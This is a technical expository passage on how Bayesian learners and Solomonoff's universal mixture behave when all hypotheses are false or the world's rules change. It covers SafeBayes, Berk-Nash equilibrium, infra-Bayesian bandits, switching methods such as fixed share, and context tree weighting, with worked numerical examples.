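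A random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often, so the favorite changes infinitely often. The swan rule showed the same endless revision on its worst data. But the average wait between changes is infinite. In half of all runs, the favorite stays the same from toss 10,000 to toss 20,000, and someone who looked only at the learner's weights during that stretch would see a firm, stable conviction.

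The learner's forecasts are poor throughout, nearly always close to 1/3 or 2/3 and seldom near 1/2. Over 10,000 tosses, its total log loss is typically about 10,800 bits, compared with 10,000 for a forecaster who treats the coin as fair.

Checking the hypothesis 2/3 against the observed frequency of heads would expose the error. After 10,000 tosses, a frequency so close to one half has a probability of less than 2^(−700) under that hypothesis. Bayes' rule does not use this fact, because it compares the hypotheses only with each other, and the other hypothesis fits just as badly.

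*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses a similar coin, with the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, and mentions Ziheng Yang's conjecture that the same effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident. Even without a tie, false hypotheses slow learning down. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the hypothesis 0.8 is closer than 0.2, but after 50 tosses it is still not ahead in about one run in ten. If 0.8 were true, this would almost never happen.

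### What carries over to the universal mixture

The universal mixture M contains the fair coin, which has a very short program, so M learns to forecast one half. More generally, for any two computable hypotheses, M's class contains a third that averages their forecasts at every step, as the fair coin does for hypotheses that forecast 2/3 and 1/3.

In an uncomputable world, M can still end up with a closest false hypothesis. Suppose fair coin tosses, made in advance, set the chance of rain on each future day to either 2/3 or 1/3. The endless list of these chances is almost certainly uncomputable, and so is the law of the weather. Without the list, the rainy and dry days look exactly like tosses of a fair coin, and M's forecasts converge to one half with probability 1. A forecaster with the list loses 0.918 bits per day, and M loses 0.082 bits more every day forever. This error stays undetected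 because the weather record almost certainly passes every computable test for fair coin tosses.

M does not swing between false certainties here, and no computable forecaster does appreciably better, because M's extra log loss has a constant bound. But a high weight no longer indicates that a hypothesis is true. A hypothesis with nearly all the weight has predicted better than its rivals, but it may still be false about every day.

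### Regression with misleading easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen show that a Bayesian learner can go badly wrong when a standard statistical model fails to meet the conditions of Berk's theorem. Their learner predicts a number from up to 50 inputs. Each hypothesis is a linear formula plus normally distributed noise, and the formulas come in nested groups that use no inputs, the first input, the first two, and so on. In the true process, the number is one tenth of the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The right formula is therefore among the hypotheses, but they all include the false assumption that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

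A fair coin flip determines whether each data point is ordinary or easy. At an easy point, the inputs and the number to predict are all exactly zero. Ordinary points have a noise variance of 1/20, so the average over all points is 1/40. In the control experiment, there are no easy points, the variance is 1/40 everywhere, and the hypotheses include the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs.

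In the control experiment, the Bayesian learner did very well. In the other experiment, it gave most of its weight to formulas with far too many inputs. Its squared error, averaged over the first 100 points, was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. The poor performance is surprising because the easy points lie exactly on the right formula, so one might expect them to help. Several standard alternatives, including cross-validation, also had serious trouble with these data.

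The learner's log loss was excellent throughout. Its forecast is a weighted average over many hypotheses, and this average can have a shape that no single hypothesis has, very confident when all the inputs are zero and much less so elsewhere. It gains more from confident forecasts at the all-zero points than it loses from bad forecasts at the others, so it beats the best single hypothesis in log loss, even though nearly all the hypotheses in it are poor and its squared error is large.

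This success is so improbable under the learner's assumptions that the learner could notice something is wrong. If its prior and hypotheses were correct, the combined forecast would have at most an e^(−K) chance of beating a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K units of log loss (in natural logarithms). In one run, the combined forecast's lead after about 90 data points should have had a probability below e^(−30).

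Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs the learner would never recover. In 2007, Grünwald and John Langford proved that a Bayesian learner can fail permanently in this way, in a more artificial classification problem. The regression experiment shows what can happen with data that Grünwald and van Ommen call "very 'evilly chosen'". They leave open how often real data have the same effect.

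### Whether a mixture is still the best predictor

Even if an agent distrusts each of its hypotheses, some mixture of them may predict as well as any predictor could. Daniil Ryabko has shown that such a mixture always exists when the true law belongs to the class of hypotheses. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) proves that, for any class, some mixture of countably many members achieves the lowest worst-case average loss that any predictor can achieve on the laws in the class. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) adds a bound for finite times: for any predictor, there is a mixture over the class whose expected total loss after n observations is higher by at most order log n, whichever law in the class is true.

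If the truth can lie outside the hypothesis class, every Bayesian mixture over the class can fail. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, constructs a class for which some predictor does as well as the best member on any data, apart from an extra average loss that shrinks to zero in the long run. But for every Bayesian mixture over this class, there is some data on which the mixture does worse than the best member by a fixed amount per observation.

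The construction includes one hypothesis for each sequence of zeros and ones in which one third of the symbols are ones in the long run. As long as the data follow its sequence, the hypothesis assigns probability 1/3 to a 1 and 2/3 to a 0. Once the data depart from the sequence, it predicts the symbol 2 forever. On its own sequence, each hypothesis loses 0.918 bits per symbol, the same as a biased-coin model with those probabilities.

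A mixture has to divide its prior weight among all these sequences. About 2^(0.918n) different beginnings of length n are typical, so the division adds another 0.918 bits per symbol to its loss on average. The mixture loses about 1.84 bits per symbol in total, more than the 1.58 bits a forecaster would lose by treating 0, 1 and 2 as equally likely. The plain biased coin would have sufficed, but it is not in the class, and no mixture of the members reproduces it.

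Such a class must be uncountable. M's class is countable, and dominance keeps M's loss within a constant of every member's, so Ryabko's negative result does not apply to M. For anyone not using M, Ryabko recommends a class large enough to contain the truth, even if that makes some error unavoidable. A statistician who understands only part of a process can treat the rest as arbitrary. If the error of at least one predictor in the class vanishes in the long run on the actual data, then some mixture's error vanishes too, even if all the hypotheses are false.

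### Good forecasts and bad choices

The closest hypothesis may be the wrong one for an agent to act on, because the divergence counts every bit of an observation equally, whether or not it is relevant to reward. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. It always sees the gamble's outcome, even when it doesn't take the gamble. It also sees a lamp that is on 90 percent of the time and is irrelevant to reward.

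The agent has two hypotheses, both false. Hypothesis A is right about the lamp but gives the gamble only a 40 percent chance of paying. Hypothesis B is right about the gamble but treats the lamp as a fair coin. A's error adds an average of 0.117 bits per step to its log loss and B's adds 0.531, so the log odds shift toward A by an average of 0.414 bits per step. After 100 steps the odds in favor of A are about 2^41 to 1. The agent therefore keeps taking the safe reward, which yields 0.1 less per step on average than the gamble, even though it sees the gamble pay off 60 percent of the time.

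In this example the data don't depend on what the agent does. If they do, the agent's behavior also affects which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) prove in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that if the behavior of misspecified Bayesian learners converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs put all their weight on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured on the data that the strategy generates.

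One example is based on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor sees a student perform, responds with praise or criticism, and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are actually independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the response makes no difference. But in every hypothesis the instructor considers, the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the response plus noise. The instructor wants the second performance to be good. Criticizing above-average work or praising below-average work reduces the instructor's payoff by κ times the distance of the performance from the average.

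To find the equilibrium for κ = 2, suppose the instructor starts by criticizing every below-average performance and praising every above-average one. Criticized performances average −0.80 and the ones that follow average 0, so the best-fitting effect of criticism is +0.80. By the same reasoning, the best-fitting effect of praise is −0.80. Criticism therefore seems better than praise by 1.60, so it seems worthwhile to criticize any performance up to 0.80 above average.

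This change of policy alters the data, because the instructor now praises only the very best performances, which are followed by even larger drops. The apparent advantage of criticism grows to 1.73, and the instructor raises the bar again. The bar eventually settles at 0.88, where the apparent advantage is 1.77 and the instructor criticizes 81 percent of all performances. The undeserved criticism causes a loss of about 0.26 per performance and has no benefit. If κ is 1, the bar never settles, because the best-fitting beliefs at any bar justify a higher one.

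The instructor keeps using both actions and has unlimited data about each, unlike the agent with two levers in the first section, which was wrong about an action it never tried. The prior causes the error in some cases of lock-in, but not here, since for κ = 2 the equilibrium is the same whatever prior the instructor has over these hypotheses. Tossing a coin to choose between praise and criticism would remove the error for a while, because both groups of first performances would then average zero, and so would both best-fitting effects. But the instructor would conclude that honest feedback is best, go back to it, and produce the misleading data again.

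The agent's behavior may also never converge. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's cases is a monopolist who sets prices using a false model of demand. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that in one version of this case, the monopolist cannot settle on any single price.

### Slower updating

The most modest repair is tempered updating, which raises every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With a power of 1/2, each toss of the fair coin moves the log odds by half a bit, and after 10,000 tosses the odds are typically on the order of 2^50 to 1 instead of 2^100 to 1.

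The right power depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries a range of powers on the data. In its basic form, it measures how well single hypotheses drawn according to the current weights would have forecast each new point, and keeps the power with the best record. A power therefore gets no credit if the combined forecast does well only because it has a shape that no single hypothesis has. In the regression problem, most versions of SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary Bayesian learning when the hypotheses included the truth, and far better when they did not. With easy points in the data, these versions needed about twice as many points to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Choosing the power by Bayesian methods failed.

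Grünwald proved in 2012 that with SafeBayes, the average of all the learner's past and present weights concentrates on the closest hypothesis. The proof requires that the probabilities any two hypotheses give to the same outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor, and the regression model violates this condition. Tempering also slows learning when one of the hypotheses is true. With a power of 1/2, the learner needs twice as many observations to reach the same odds. Jewson notes that a single power generally can't correct the stated uncertainty for all the quantities a model estimates.

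A more serious limitation for an agent is that a fixed power changes how fast it learns, but the weight still goes to the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. The instructor would end up with the same bar, and the agent with the gamble would still settle on hypothesis A, but take longer to do so.

To change which hypothesis the agent ends up favoring, one has to replace log loss with another measure of fit. Jewson describes many such measures, most of which limit the influence of rare or extreme observations. An agent using them usually learns somewhat more slowly if its model is right, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the new measure relative to the prior. If the agent scored its two hypotheses only on their forecasts for the gamble, it would come to favor B, but it would have to know in advance which observations matter.

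### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, allows hypotheses that don't give a probability for everything. For each action, a hypothesis can give a closed, convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and require only that the outcome follow one of them. For example, a hypothesis might require that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeat the bit before it and leave the odd-numbered bits open. Such a hypothesis can be true of a world far too complex for the agent to describe.

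*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the idea to repeated choices among options, or arms. In each round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution over outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The outcome determines the reward. The value of an arm is its expected reward under the worst allowed distribution, and the value of a hypothesis is the value of its best arm. The agent's regret over T rounds is T times the value of the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward.

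Suppose the true hypothesis is that, in every round, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability of at least 0.5 and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability of at least 0.3. The value is 0.5, so an agent with low regret must earn nearly 0.5 per round on average, however the probabilities vary above these minimums, but it doesn't have to predict how they vary.

This benchmark is lower than the usual one, since an agent that stays with arm 1 has no regret even if arm 2 pays every time. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses may be true at once. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that arm 2 pays with a probability of at least 0.8, an agent with low regret on every hypothesis must earn nearly 0.8. The guarantee is therefore as strong as the most useful true hypothesis in the class. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always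 true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

The lower benchmark makes learning possible where it otherwise would not be. In some problems of this type, any agent's regret relative to the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret over T rounds to grow no faster than T raised to some power below 1. For a class with linear structure, they prove a bound of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. They prove a similar bound for repeated episodes with finitely many states. Their algorithm requires too much computation to be practical.

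*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) shows that in one linear case, an algorithm with regret of order √T runs in polynomial time. In a simpler version, with regret of order T^(2/3), the agent keeps a deliberately small set of average outcomes that it believes the adversary can produce. It picks the arm whose worst case within this set is best, or an arm for which the set is still empty, and plays it for a whole block of rounds. If the block's average outcome lies outside the set, the agent enlarges the set to include it. A set that is too small makes the arms look better than they are, so the agent tries them and discovers what it has overlooked. With blocks of n rounds, the agent can enlarge the set only about log n times. The set may never cover everything the adversary could do, because the agent doesn't need to know about options the adversary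 never uses.

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. Even slightly weaker assumptions about the world can therefore require more computation than any real agent could perform.

An agent that plans for the worst case also needs a different rule for learning from observations. Suppose a signal appears with probability one half, and two laws are possible. If the signal does not appear, the agent gets a reward of 1 under the first law and 0 under the second. If the signal appears, the agent must choose between a risky action, which earns 0.2 under the first law and 0.8 under the second, and a steady action, which earns 0.5 under both.

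| Plan | Expected total, first law | Expected total, second law | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action if the signal appears | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Steady action if the signal appears | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the signal appears, the risky plan has the better worst case. After the signal, an agent that ignores the other branch sees a worst case of 0.2 for the risky action and 0.5 for the alternative, so it abandons its plan. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by recording, for each law, the expected reward on the branches that did not occur. The agent adds this amount when it compares actions, so it still prefers the risky one.

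In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first small agent that works this way. It handles only decisions with finitely many outcomes and no state carried over between rounds. If all its uncertainty is expressed as ordinary probabilities, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent. In an environment where some uncertainty had no probabilities attached, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard agents. It also chose the most profitable option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has set the rewards based on its forecast of the agent's choice.

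The guarantees so far cover settings where each round or episode starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. AIXI, however, acts in a single history that never restarts.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Credal sets also arise naturally in AIXI's mathematics. Researchers have usually interpreted the probability missing from the semimeasures in AIXI's mixture as the chance that the interaction ends, meaning that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next. Each semimeasure then represents the credal set of all distributions that give every event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. The agent evaluates a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in this set, a quantity called a Choquet integral.

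If a reward of 0 is always possible and no reward is negative, the worst case is that all the missing probability goes to futures without any further reward. These futures are worth exactly as much as death, so assuming the worst is equivalent to treating the missing probability as death. The version of AIXI that counts every reward received therefore already acts as if it expected the worst wherever its hypotheses leave probability unassigned.

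With other rewards, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half of the remaining probability goes missing each time the agent takes it. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 has value 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so action 1 is better. If missing probability means ignorance, and the agent knows that no reward is ever below 1, the worst case is a reward of 1 from then on. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, so action 2 is better.

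Under the new reading, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below for a wide class of utility functions, which is not possible in general if missing probability means death. But this doesn't directly make AIXI easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that reading missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a principled way of redistributing the missing probability might be better.

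Their proposal helps only when a hypothesis fails to make a forecast, not when it makes a complete but false one. For instance, the two hypotheses about the fair coin each give heads and tails probabilities that add up to one. Each therefore has a credal set with a single member, so an agent using the Choquet integral would bet on them exactly as an ordinary Bayesian does.

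## Worlds whose rules change

Many false hypotheses are accurate for a while. A shopkeeper's model of demand may fit for years and then fail when a competitor opens across the street. A process is stationary if the probabilities for any stretch of observations don't depend on when the stretch begins. Many theorems about learning assume stationarity, and some also assume that observations are independent. Others assume the Markov property, which means that the next observation depends only on the present state.

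Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, states that Solomonoff's theorem requires only that some computable law generates the sequence, so it needs none of the assumptions above.

### One law for the whole history

A fixed law can include changes. For example, a machine that moves to its next setting every thousand steps, in a fixed order, follows a single short law. Meulemans and colleagues emphasize that if the true law is among the hypotheses, Bayesian forecasts converge even when the future differs from the past, as it does when other agents are learning.

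Universal learning still assumes regularity when the world's rules change. Hutter writes that it is possible if the data have "some effective structure", of any kind. In a changing world, this means a program must be able to compute the changes, or at least their probabilities, and the program must be short for the error bound to be useful. Hutter adds that a counting argument shows errors on the order of K(μ) are unavoidable for most laws, so better prior weights would not help much.

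Changes at random times can still follow a computable law. Suppose a hidden switch determines whether the chance of rain is high or low, and has a 1 percent chance of flipping each day. A short program can calculate the resulting probabilities, so M's forecasts approach those of someone who knows the law but not when the switch will flip.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a world stationary. If a fair coin sets the switch on the first day, the weather is stationary in the statistician's sense, because every day has the same probabilities. But researchers who study bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, call a problem nonstationary whenever its hidden state can change, as Min and Russo (2023) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*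 (2023) proposes to classify bandits by what the agent could experience. Under this definition, a bandit is stationary if the probabilities of a series of rewards depend on the agent's actions but not on when the agent takes them. A reward governed by the hidden switch fails this test, because rewards on neighboring days resemble each other more than rewards a year apart.

These distinctions make no difference to M, which includes "rule A until step 5,000, then rule B" as one hypothesis among others, just as "green until time t, then blue" is one hypothesis about emeralds.

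### What unpredictable switches cost

To find the cost of changes that follow no rule, we can compare M with a forecaster who has the full timetable of changes. Suppose a stream of a million steps switches k times among four known regimes, each with its own computable law. There are "a million choose k" ways to place the switches, and a program can single out one of them with the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. Naming one of four regimes takes two bits, and there are k + 1 regimes to name, counting the first. By dominance, M's extra loss is therefore at most

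log₂ (1,000,000 choose k) + 2(k + 1) bits,

plus about 20 bits to state k and a constant for the four laws and the instructions.

| Switches | Bits for the times | Bits for the regimes | Total | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 178 | 22 | 200 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 11,400 | 2,000 | 13,400 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 80,800 | 20,000 | 100,800 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 469,000 | 200,000 | 669,000 | 0.67 |

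The average extra loss approaches zero if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the number of switches is the square root of the number of steps, there are 1,000 switches in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million, and the bound falls from 0.013 to 0.0017 bits per step. If switches continue at a rate of one per hundred steps, the bound stays at about 0.1 bits per step. At about 170,000 switches per million steps, the bound reaches one bit per step and no longer guarantees anything useful for a stream of bits.

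These figures are upper limits. Confusing two regimes adds little loss if their forecasts are nearly the same. But the loss can also come close to the limits. Suppose each regime always produces its own symbol, and the timetable is random, with a switch to a different regime at one step in a hundred on average. The stream then contains only the information in the timetable, and any forecaster without the timetable loses at least 0.097 bits per step on average.

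### Methods that track changes

M needs no special mechanism for change because some of its hypotheses include rule changes. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses all assume fixed rules does much worse. Suppose it has two hypotheses about a coin, that the probability of heads is always 2/3 or always 1/3, and the probability is 2/3 for the first 300,000 tosses. The log odds in favor of the first hypothesis grow by an average of a third of a bit per toss, to about 100,000 bits. If the probability then changes to 1/3, the learner needs about another 300,000 tosses to favor the second hypothesis.

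Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method prevents this. After each Bayesian update, it takes a fixed fraction of the total weight (the switching rate) and divides it equally among the hypotheses. With a rate of 1/1,000, neither coin hypothesis's weight falls below 1/2,000. The odds therefore stay below 11 bits, and after a change the learner needs only about 30 tosses to bring them back to even.

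*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) identifies two weaknesses of fixed share. First, the method needs a switching rate chosen in advance, and a bad choice can greatly increase the bound on its extra loss. For ten switches among four regimes in a million steps, the bound is about 200 bits with the ideal rate of 1/100,000, but about 14,600 bits with a rate of 1/100. Second, the method keeps incurring extra loss after the switches stop. At a rate of 1/1,000, the bound grows by about 1,440 bits for every million steps without a switch.

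A method by Paul Volf and Frans Willems learns the rate from the data. Over a million steps, its loss is at most 11 bits more than that of fixed share with the best rate, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of steps. Another solution is to let the rate fall as 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. Each switch then adds at most about log₂ t bits to the loss, beyond the bits needed to identify the new regime.

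A switching rate that falls faster allows for the possibility that the switches end. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) introduced this idea as the switch distribution, for choosing between statistical models when the source of the data may not change at all. The model that predicts best can still change. A simple model often predicts best at first, and a complex one overtakes it once there are enough data to estimate its parameters. An ordinary Bayesian mixture is slow to favor the complex model, because that model must first make up for how much worse it predicted at the beginning.

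These methods all choose from a list of forecasters. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that needs only one base model, which it restarts on each segment of the data. The method gives half its weight to the possibility that an interval is one segment and half to the possibility that there is a cut in the middle. It then applies the same rule to the two shorter intervals. Repeated halving can divide 32 steps into segments in 458,330 ways, but the method averages over all of them in time proportional to n log n for n steps.

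Restricting splits to midpoints saves time, but the method then handles some changes less efficiently than others. In a stream of 2^20 steps, slightly more than a million, a single change exactly in the middle takes 3 bits to encode. If the change comes one step later, the method needs 21 segments to isolate it, uses 39 bits to encode them, and restarts the base model in each segment.

| Method | Chance of a switch | What it presupposes |
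|---|---|---|
| Mixture of permanent regimes | Zero | One regime holds forever |
| Fixed share | The same at every step | Switches keep coming at a known rate |
| Learned rate | Estimated from past switches | Switches keep coming at a steady rate |
| Rate of 1/t | Falls slowly | Switches become rarer but never end |
| Switch distribution | Falls quickly | Switches come mostly early and may end |
| Run-length model | Depends on the time since the last switch | The lengths of the regimes all follow one distribution |
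| Partition tree weighting | Highest at the midpoints of large intervals | Long stretches without change, each of which the base model fits |

When one of a method's assumptions is false, the method usually still works but has a higher loss. The exception is the assumption that some forecaster on the list, or the base model, fits each stretch. If that is false, the method has nothing good to switch to. Using M doesn't require choosing among these methods. If a method's forecasters and rates are computable, the method is a program, so M's total loss exceeds the method's by at most a constant.

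### Whether the changes have stopped

A learner might want to know whether the rules have stopped changing. In the easiest case, it sees every switch when it happens. The claim that the changes have stopped then has the same form as "only finitely many swans are black", so the learner can verify it in the limit by answering "not yet" at each switch and "stopped" at every other step.

No method can decide in the limit whether the rules eventually stop changing. As with the swans, any method fails if the rules change once more each time it outputs "stopped".

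An assumption about the gaps between switches makes it decidable whether the switches have stopped. If the learner knows that any further switch must come within 10,000 steps of the last one, it can be certain they have stopped after 10,000 steps without a switch. The learner doesn't even need to know the limit, as long as it can assume that the gaps have one if the switches never end. It then answers "stopped" exactly when the current stretch without a switch is longer than every earlier one, and "not yet" otherwise. If the switches end, the current stretch eventually becomes the longest and stays so. If they continue, some gap eventually equals the longest that will ever occur, and after that the answer is always "not yet". But if each gap is twice as long as the last, the assumption is false, and the learner changes its answer twice in every gap, forever.

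A Bayesian learner's prior can settle, before any data arrive, whether more switches will come. As Koolen and de Rooij observe, the method whose switching rate falls as 1/t gives probability zero to there being no more switches, because its rates add up to infinity. At step one million, it puts the chance of a switch at the next step at about one in a million but is certain that another switch will come eventually. Under one version of the switch distribution they suggest, the chance of any further switch is about 7 percent. The two learners make almost the same forecast for the next step but very different forecasts for the distant future. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore act on an assumption that no amount of data could settle.

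### What context tree weighting takes for granted

Computable approximations of AIXI assume a more stationary world than AIXI does. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a method from data compression. In 2012, Hutter considered it the most powerful systematic approximation so far. The agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

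A context is the last few symbols of the history. A context tree specifies how many of these symbols matter in each case. For every context, the method counts which symbols have followed it. If 0011 has occurred three times and a 1 followed twice, the method forecasts a 1 with a probability of about 2/3. It averages these forecasts over all trees up to a maximum depth D, giving smaller trees more weight. The number of trees is enormous, but each forecast takes time proportional to D.

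The method is so fast because it doesn't have to store the order in which the symbols came. Counts contain all the relevant information only if the same context always gives the same probabilities. Suppose a 1 follows some context with probability 0.9 in its first 10,000 occurrences and with probability 0.1 after that. After another 10,000 occurrences, the method's estimate has only fallen to about 0.5, unless longer contexts reveal which rule is in force. M's predictions can instead be based on a program that includes the switch. Encoding the switch takes a few dozen bits if the two rules are simple.

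Partition tree weighting accepts any base model, so it could restart context tree weighting after each change. But every segment then starts with empty counts, so if an old rule comes back, the method has to learn it again, whereas a program in M's mixture can reuse it.

### Changes that matter to an agent

A changing world can be easier to act in than to predict, because the best action may stay the same while much else changes. Min and Russo simulate a choice between two options whose rewards share a large, rapid fluctuation, while the difference between the rewards changes slowly. In one run of 1,000 periods, the better option changed only five times. The performance of several standard algorithms depended on how quickly the difference changed and hardly at all on the shared fluctuation.

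Their main theorem explains this by bounding an agent's average regret, the reward it loses per period by not always choosing the option that is best at the moment. The bound depends on the entropy rate of the best action, roughly the number of bits per period needed to report which action is best. This resembles the information needed to specify the timetable, but changes that leave the best action the same add nothing to it. If the best option changes S times in T periods, total regret grows at most as fast as √(S·T), apart from logarithmic factors. When changes come too fast to follow, the agent can still compete with a less demanding benchmark, a sequence of actions that changes less often.

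The theorem assumes that the agent knows the probabilities with which the environment changes. It also assumes that the agent's actions don't influence those changes, which rules out an agent that causes a change it cannot reverse. An agent in a changing environment also has to keep giving up some reward to explore. If the reward from the unused lever could change, the agent with two levers would have to keep testing that lever to find out.

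### When the world is bigger than the agent

A fixed law can look like a changing one to an agent with little memory. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that a process may be stationary given the complete history but appear non-stationary to an agent that keeps only a compressed version of it. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 for a thousand steps, then with probability 0.1 for the next thousand, alternating forever. A forecaster that can count the steps loses 0.47 bits per step. If an agent can store only its current probability for a 1, the best permanent value is one half, which loses one bit per step. Although the law is fixed, the agent does better if it keeps moving that probability slightly toward each new bit, which loses only a little over half a bit per step.

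The big world hypothesis generalizes this situation. According to the hypothesis, the world in many problems is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy (*AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, Amii's 2023 announcement of a talk by the computer scientist Khurram Javed). In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) argue from the same idea that such an agent needs to learn continually.

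*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) derives an agent's limits from the fact that it is part of its environment. The environment can run any algorithm, and the same local rule applies everywhere in it. One example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbors. An agent is a finite pattern inside such an environment, with inputs, outputs and an internal state. Unlike AIXI, it has only finitely many internal states, whatever its size, so there are behaviors it cannot produce.

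Lewandowski and colleagues then define interactivity, which measures how complex yet predictable an agent's behavior is. It is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus their complexity given the past inputs and outputs. Random behavior scores low because the past doesn't help predict it, and repetitive behavior scores low because there is little to predict. They prove that an agent's maximum interactivity rises with its capacity.

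No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the practical measure uses prediction errors instead. It is the error of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. An agent that maximizes this measure provably does worse if it stops learning. Part of this result follows from the definition, because once the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference is zero. The theorem does not show that an agent pursuing some other reward must keep learning.

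The experiments contain no outside world either. The agent observes only its own previous action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a linear predictor forecasts its future actions. The agent has to choose actions that a learning copy of the predictor can predict but a frozen copy can't. Policies built from deep linear networks kept doing this, producing a slowly shifting wave, and they scored higher with more capacity, especially with more layers. Policies built from ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that instability in their training method may partly explain the difference.

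These results do not show that the world seems to change for every bounded agent. For example, an agent in a region of the Game of Life where nothing changes receives the same input at every step, however large the rest of the grid is.

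## The assumption that simple worlds are likelier

A world whose rules keep changing, or that is much larger than the agent, usually takes a long program to describe, and the universal mixture M gives long programs little weight. People often conflate three claims when discussing this preference. The first is that M gives short programs more weight, which is true because Solomonoff constructed it that way. The second is that the true law is simple, which is a claim about the world and may be false. The third is that preferring simple hypotheses helps a learner find the truth, which is a claim about method and could hold even in a complicated world.

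### Some preference is unavoidable

No prior can spread its weight equally over infinitely many hypotheses. If each had a weight of one in a million, any million and one of them would add up to more than one, the maximum total. In general, at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more. Since only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, the weights must shrink toward zero as the hypotheses become more complex, however the learner distributes them.

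This still leaves a learner free to give half its weight to a single law of a billion bits. But a program that computes these weights must then contain roughly a billion bits, because the favored law can be recovered from it, so the complexity has only moved from the law into the prior. For the same reason, if a program can approximate a set of weights from below, those weights exceed 2^(−K) by at most a constant factor, which depends on the program's length. The online post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* counts this kind of optimality among the advantages of Solomonoff's weights.

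### A law of a hundred bits and a law of a billion

M's guarantee holds for every law in its class, but the error bound grows in proportion to the law's complexity. The last column of the table assumes one observation per second.

| Complexity of the law | Extra log loss, at most | Expected number of forecasts off by 0.1 or more, at most | Time if these came in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 100 bits | 3,466 | 58 minutes |
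| 1 billion bits | 1 billion bits | 34.7 billion | 1,100 years |

M's log loss is far below this limit on some complex laws but close to it on others. Suppose the stream repeats a block of a billion random bits forever. During the first block, which lasts about 32 years, M loses about one bit per step and guesses half the bits wrong, as would any forecaster that didn't already have the block. M detects the repetition soon after the second block begins and is almost always right from then on.

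An agent in such a world would treat the first block as noise. If it discounts geometrically with γ = 0.99, being able to predict everything in 32 years' time is worth almost nothing to it.

In this example, M's forecasts stay near one half while it has too little data to predict the outcome. But its forecasts can be overconfident when a complex law produces data that fit a simpler law for a long time. Suppose the true law differs from a simple one only in a single exception, which takes 40 more bits to specify. Until the exception occurs, both laws fit the data equally well, so the true law keeps only about a trillionth of the simple law's weight. When the exception occurs, M incurs a log loss of about 40 bits, and then its forecasts recover.

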